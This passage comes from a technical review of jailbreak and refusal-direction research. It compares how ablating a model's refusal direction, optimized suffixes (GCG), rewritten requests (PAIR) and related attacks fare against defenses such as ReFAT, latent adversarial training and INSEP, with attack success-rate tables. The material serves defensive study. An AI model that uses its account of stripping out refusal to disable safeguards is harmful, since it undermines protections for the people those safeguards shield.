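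Ball and colleagues also measured a harmfulness direction, the difference in means between harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. In most models, successful jailbreaks weakened this direction at the end of the request. But the jailbreaks that weakened it most weren't consistently the ones that worked most often. One jailbreak, which gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model an evil persona, weakened the direction relatively little but succeeded on 97% of requests.

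They conclude that making a request look less harmful may not be the only way to jailbreak a model. The mismatch could also be explained by the model complying whenever its refusal score falls below a threshold, because an attack that lowers the score to just below the threshold would then work as well as one that lowers it much further. The measurements covered only successful attacks, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

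### Whether ablation is the worst case

Yu and colleagues make the stronger claim that ablating the refusal direction "approximates the worst-case perturbation". If so, an optimizer would find little beyond that direction.

To test the claim, the researchers compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors on each harmful request. They added these unit vectors to the residual stream at every layer and ranked them by how much each changed the likelihood of a refusal relative to that of a compliant reply. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

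Random vectors are a very weak baseline. In a model of width 4,096, the best of 99 will have a cosine of only about 0.04 with the readout. If the readout is roughly linear, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 would almost always have a larger effect than all 99, but only a tenth of the effect of an equal step along the readout itself. The test also added a short vector, whereas ablation removes the whole component along a direction.

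Testing the claim requires a comparison with the best vector of the same length that gradient descent can find. Wollschläger and colleagues later came closer to this comparison for universal directions, and ablating their trained directions worked about as well as ablating the difference in means. Their result makes the claim more plausible for ablation with a single fixed direction, but it doesn't cover perturbations computed for each prompt.

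### Two ways to train against perturbations

Adversarial training combines a search for the most damaging perturbation with an update that teaches the model to withstand it. If θ stands for the model's weights and y for a refusal, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{\theta}\big(\mathbf{h}(x)+\boldsymbol{\delta},\,y\big)\Big].$$

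The inner search keeps the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation δ, with norm at most ε, that makes refusal as unlikely as possible. The outer update then changes the weights to make the model refuse despite the perturbation. Training repeats both steps, so each search attacks the latest version of the model.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, describe how latent adversarial training developed. Earlier work on language models usually perturbed the input embeddings. Casper and colleagues (2024) perturbed the hidden layers instead, hoping to expose weaknesses without finding the prompts that trigger them. Sheshadri and colleagues then aimed the perturbations at particular harmful behaviors.

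Yu and colleagues replaced the inner search with a fixed operation. Their method, ReFAT, subtracts the difference in means r from the activations on harmful prompts in about half of the training steps and trains the model to refuse in either case. With p as the probability of removing the direction, the loss on harmful prompts is

$$-\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,\,\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{r})\big]\;-\;(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,\,\mathbf{h})\big].$$

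A second term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests. Subtracting r moves the average harmful activation onto the average harmless one, so the model has to recognize harm from other differences between the prompts. ReFAT recalculates r every few steps because the model's activations change as it learns. It needs no gradients to construct the perturbation, and Yu and colleagues estimate that it takes about a tenth as much computation as latent adversarial training. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that removes only the coordinates that differ most consistently between harmful and harmless prompts.

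### Uneven protection in Llama 3

Yu and colleagues tested the defenses on 400 harmful requests and averaged the attack success rates from three automatic judges. Their ablation attack sets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Training | No attack | Ablation | Optimized suffix (GCG) | Rewritten request (PAIR) |
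|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.4% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.9% | 50.8% | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 7.4% | 36.5% | 11.8% | 16.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 3.3% | 45.0% | 9.06% | 20.7% |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 10.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% |

ReFAT, which trains a model against removal of the refusal direction, reduced the success rate of ablating that direction from 53.3% to 10.4%. It also halved the success rate of GCG, which optimizes text. Latent adversarial training, which uses optimized hidden-state perturbations, protected better against GCG but barely helped against ablation. Compared with no attack, ablation raised the success rate by about 42 points in the latent-trained model and 43 points in the original. This comparison is rough because the no-attack figures cover only the HarmBench requests.

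One possible explanation is that the optimizer mostly found perturbations that work differently from removing the refusal direction, so the model learned to resist those and stayed vulnerable to ablation. This would be evidence that optimization finds something the difference in means misses.

The other explanations concern how the perturbations were applied. Latent adversarial training limits their size, while ablation removes the whole component along the refusal direction, whatever its size. In the earlier two-coordinate example, ablation moved the average harmful activation by 2.2 units. Training on perturbations limited to one unit would not prepare a model for a change that large, even if every perturbation pointed along the refusal direction. Ablation also acts throughout the model, whereas latent adversarial training perturbs only selected layers, so later layers may not learn to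 compensate when the direction is removed there too.

The result for latent adversarial training also comes from a single model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Yu and colleagues trained the other defenses themselves on similar data, so differences in the training data or settings could explain part of the gap.

They can't account for all of it, because embedding-space training gave similarly uneven protection on two other models. On Mistral, it cut GCG's success rate from 63.5% to 19.9%, but ablation's only from 85.6% to 67.2%. On Gemma, GCG's success rate fell from 61.4% to 14.9%, and ablation's from 92.8% to 64.4%. But embedding-space training never perturbs the later layers directly, so the mismatch in layers remains.

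The table also doesn't show how well the ReFAT model withstands the perturbations used in latent adversarial training, which would be the most relevant test for optimized hidden-state jailbreaks. If removing the refusal direction is close to the worst-case perturbation, ReFAT should withstand these attacks well.

Under ablation, the ReFAT-trained Llama model often opened in a friendly tone, as the original model did, but then refused. This suggests that the intervention still affected the start of the reply, but that the model could still refuse afterward.

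Some GCG strings also jailbroke the ReFAT model by pushing it into Italian or an unusual colloquial style. Yu and colleagues suspect that the refusal direction didn't cover these cases because they computed it from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using more varied prompts. An optimizer could therefore succeed where this difference in means fails, even if a difference in means computed from a broader set of prompts would have covered those cases.

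Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce the reported results.

### What latent training does to the refusal direction

Abbas and colleagues examined how adversarial training changes the refusal direction in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They compared the original model with two adversarially trained versions, one trained against embedding perturbations and the other against perturbations at the fourth layer. The fourth-layer training used the earlier form of latent adversarial training, by Casper and colleagues, not the targeted form that Yu and colleagues tested.

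For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they calculated the difference between the two prompts' activations. They then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along each principal direction.

| Model | First component | Second component | Refusals after ablation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% | 16.9% to 23.9% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 33.9% to 42.3% |
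| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% | 13.7% to 20.1% |

Latent training concentrated about 74% of the variation in two components, compared with 54% in the original model. The researchers had expected the perturbations to disperse the refusal signal.

The last two columns show how often each model still refused 520 harmful requests after Abbas and colleagues ablated its own refusal direction. They conclude that latent training left the model more vulnerable to this attack than the original. But the two models' intervals overlap, and the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 2.4 points if we treat the samples as independent. The data therefore show no clear benefit from latent training, but they don't establish that it made the model more vulnerable. The advantage of embedding-space training is much larger and clearly outside the margin of error.

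Yu and colleagues also found that embedding-space training resisted ablation better than latent training did, using a different Llama model and a different form of latent training. This makes it less likely that the poor result for latent training was due only to the one released model.

Abbas and colleagues also tried each model's refusal direction on the others. The direction from the latent-trained model reduced refusals the most in all three. They suggest that latent training makes a model represent refusal more precisely, so a single vector captures it better. If so, training against optimized perturbations can make the difference in means a better attack vector.

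The second component's larger share doesn't imply that a second mechanism can maintain refusal by itself. If one could, ablating a single direction should have left more refusals than in the original model.

### Defenses that spread refusal

Other defenses try to make refusal depend on more than one direction. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tunes models to give longer refusals. ("Abliteration" means permanently editing a model's weights to remove its refusal direction.) With the direction removed, the fine-tuned models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the original models' refusal rates fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. The paper interprets this as evidence that longer refusals distribute the safety signal over several dimensions. Removing the direction also made the fine-tuned models less coherent, so their refusal had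 probably become more entangled with their general abilities.

Labunets obtained a weaker effect by varying only the opening words of refusals. Ablation reduced the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points in a model trained on 8 different openings and by up to 37.5 points in one trained on 16. Neither result involves an optimized perturbation, so an optimizer might still find a direction that the difference in means no longer captures.

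Coalson and Hong used optimization during training. They first looked for a refusal direction with the gradient-based method of Wollschläger and colleagues, then removed it and fine-tuned the model to refuse without it. They repeated this for ten rounds and removed all the earlier directions each time. If the columns of Q are orthogonal unit vectors that span the directions found so far, the model has to refuse with the activations

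$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}.$$

On Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions at once raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version, each training round removed only the newest direction, so the model could keep relying on the earlier ones. Ablating that version's ten directions raised the success rate to 97%. Several directions could induce refusal in that version too, so having many such directions does not by itself make refusal robust.

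The 1% result is less surprising given that training used the same intervention. It shows that the model learned to refuse new requests without those ten directions, but it doesn't show that a new search would fail to find an eleventh. Only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for linear directions can't capture.

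In a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Coalson and Hong replaced the gradient-trained directions in the training procedure with differences in means. The average success rate of four text attacks was still only 0.9%, but accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 5.1%. The gradient-trained directions therefore reduced side effects without clearly improving protection, much as they did when Wollschläger and colleagues used them as attacks.

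Across five models, six text attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time against the full method and 2.1% against latent adversarial training, a difference that was not statistically significant. GCG, optimized separately against each defended model, succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests with the full method. Both defenses thus protect well against optimized text, although latent adversarial training doesn't explicitly build redundant refusal directions.

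### Defenses that hide the direction from averaging

A defense can also leave the refusal mechanism in place but make it harder for averaging methods to find. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) edits a model so that harmful prompts produce a large extra signal at right angles to the real refusal direction. The difference in means then points mostly along the decoy, and ablating it leaves refusal intact.

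In the linear model, the decoy changes the difference in means but not the readout. Moving along the decoy has no effect on the refusal score, so an optimizer should be able to ignore it. *Fool's Gold* (2026) acknowledges that repeatedly re-estimating the direction remains a problem for every defense it evaluated, and reports that this raises attackers' success rate against the decoy defense to 65%.

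Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference itself. Their training makes harmful and harmless activations overlap along the refusal direction while preserving the model's replies. If p is an activation's component along r̂, they reduce

$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[p]+\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[p]}.$$

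The measure is large when the two groups are far apart relative to their spread, so shrinking all the activations doesn't lower it. Training recalculates r̂ at each step and selects the prompts that are easiest to separate.

The comparison covers INSEP and six other defenses on eight models, with each defense trained three times. The table gives average harm scores, from 0 to 1, for four of the defenses on Qwen 2.5 7B. ART is another defense that trains a model to refuse after ablation. The affine attack resets the component along the refusal direction to a reference value instead of zero, and the automated attack searches over ways to apply ablation.

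| Defense | Ablation | Affine ablation | Several directions | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

ReFAT hardly helped against ordinary ablation and did worse than no defense against two of the attacks. This conflicts with Yu and colleagues' results, although the model, judge and attack settings differ. Brugere and colleagues were promoting a competing defense and used default settings for every defense, so better tuning might have improved ReFAT. Still, this result and Coalson and Hong's failed attempt to reproduce ReFAT are reasons not to rely heavily on the original 10.4%.

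Latent adversarial training again gave uneven protection. It resisted affine ablation, which is closer to the version Yu and colleagues used, but not ordinary ablation or the automated search. Its protection evidently depends on the exact operation as well as the direction. Against ordinary ablation, ART did much better than no defense, but it remained vulnerable to the automated search.

INSEP withstood all four attacks on this model, including the one that removes several directions. But Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimizes a new direction on the defended model, and the prompts used for the attacks overlapped heavily with INSEP's training data.

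That missing test is especially important for INSEP. The defense reduces the information that averaging can recover, but the model must still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. As the earlier example with equal group averages showed, a fixed perturbation can then suppress refusal even though the difference in means is zero. Models trained with INSEP are therefore the ones in which gradient descent is most likely to find a perturbation that averaging misses.
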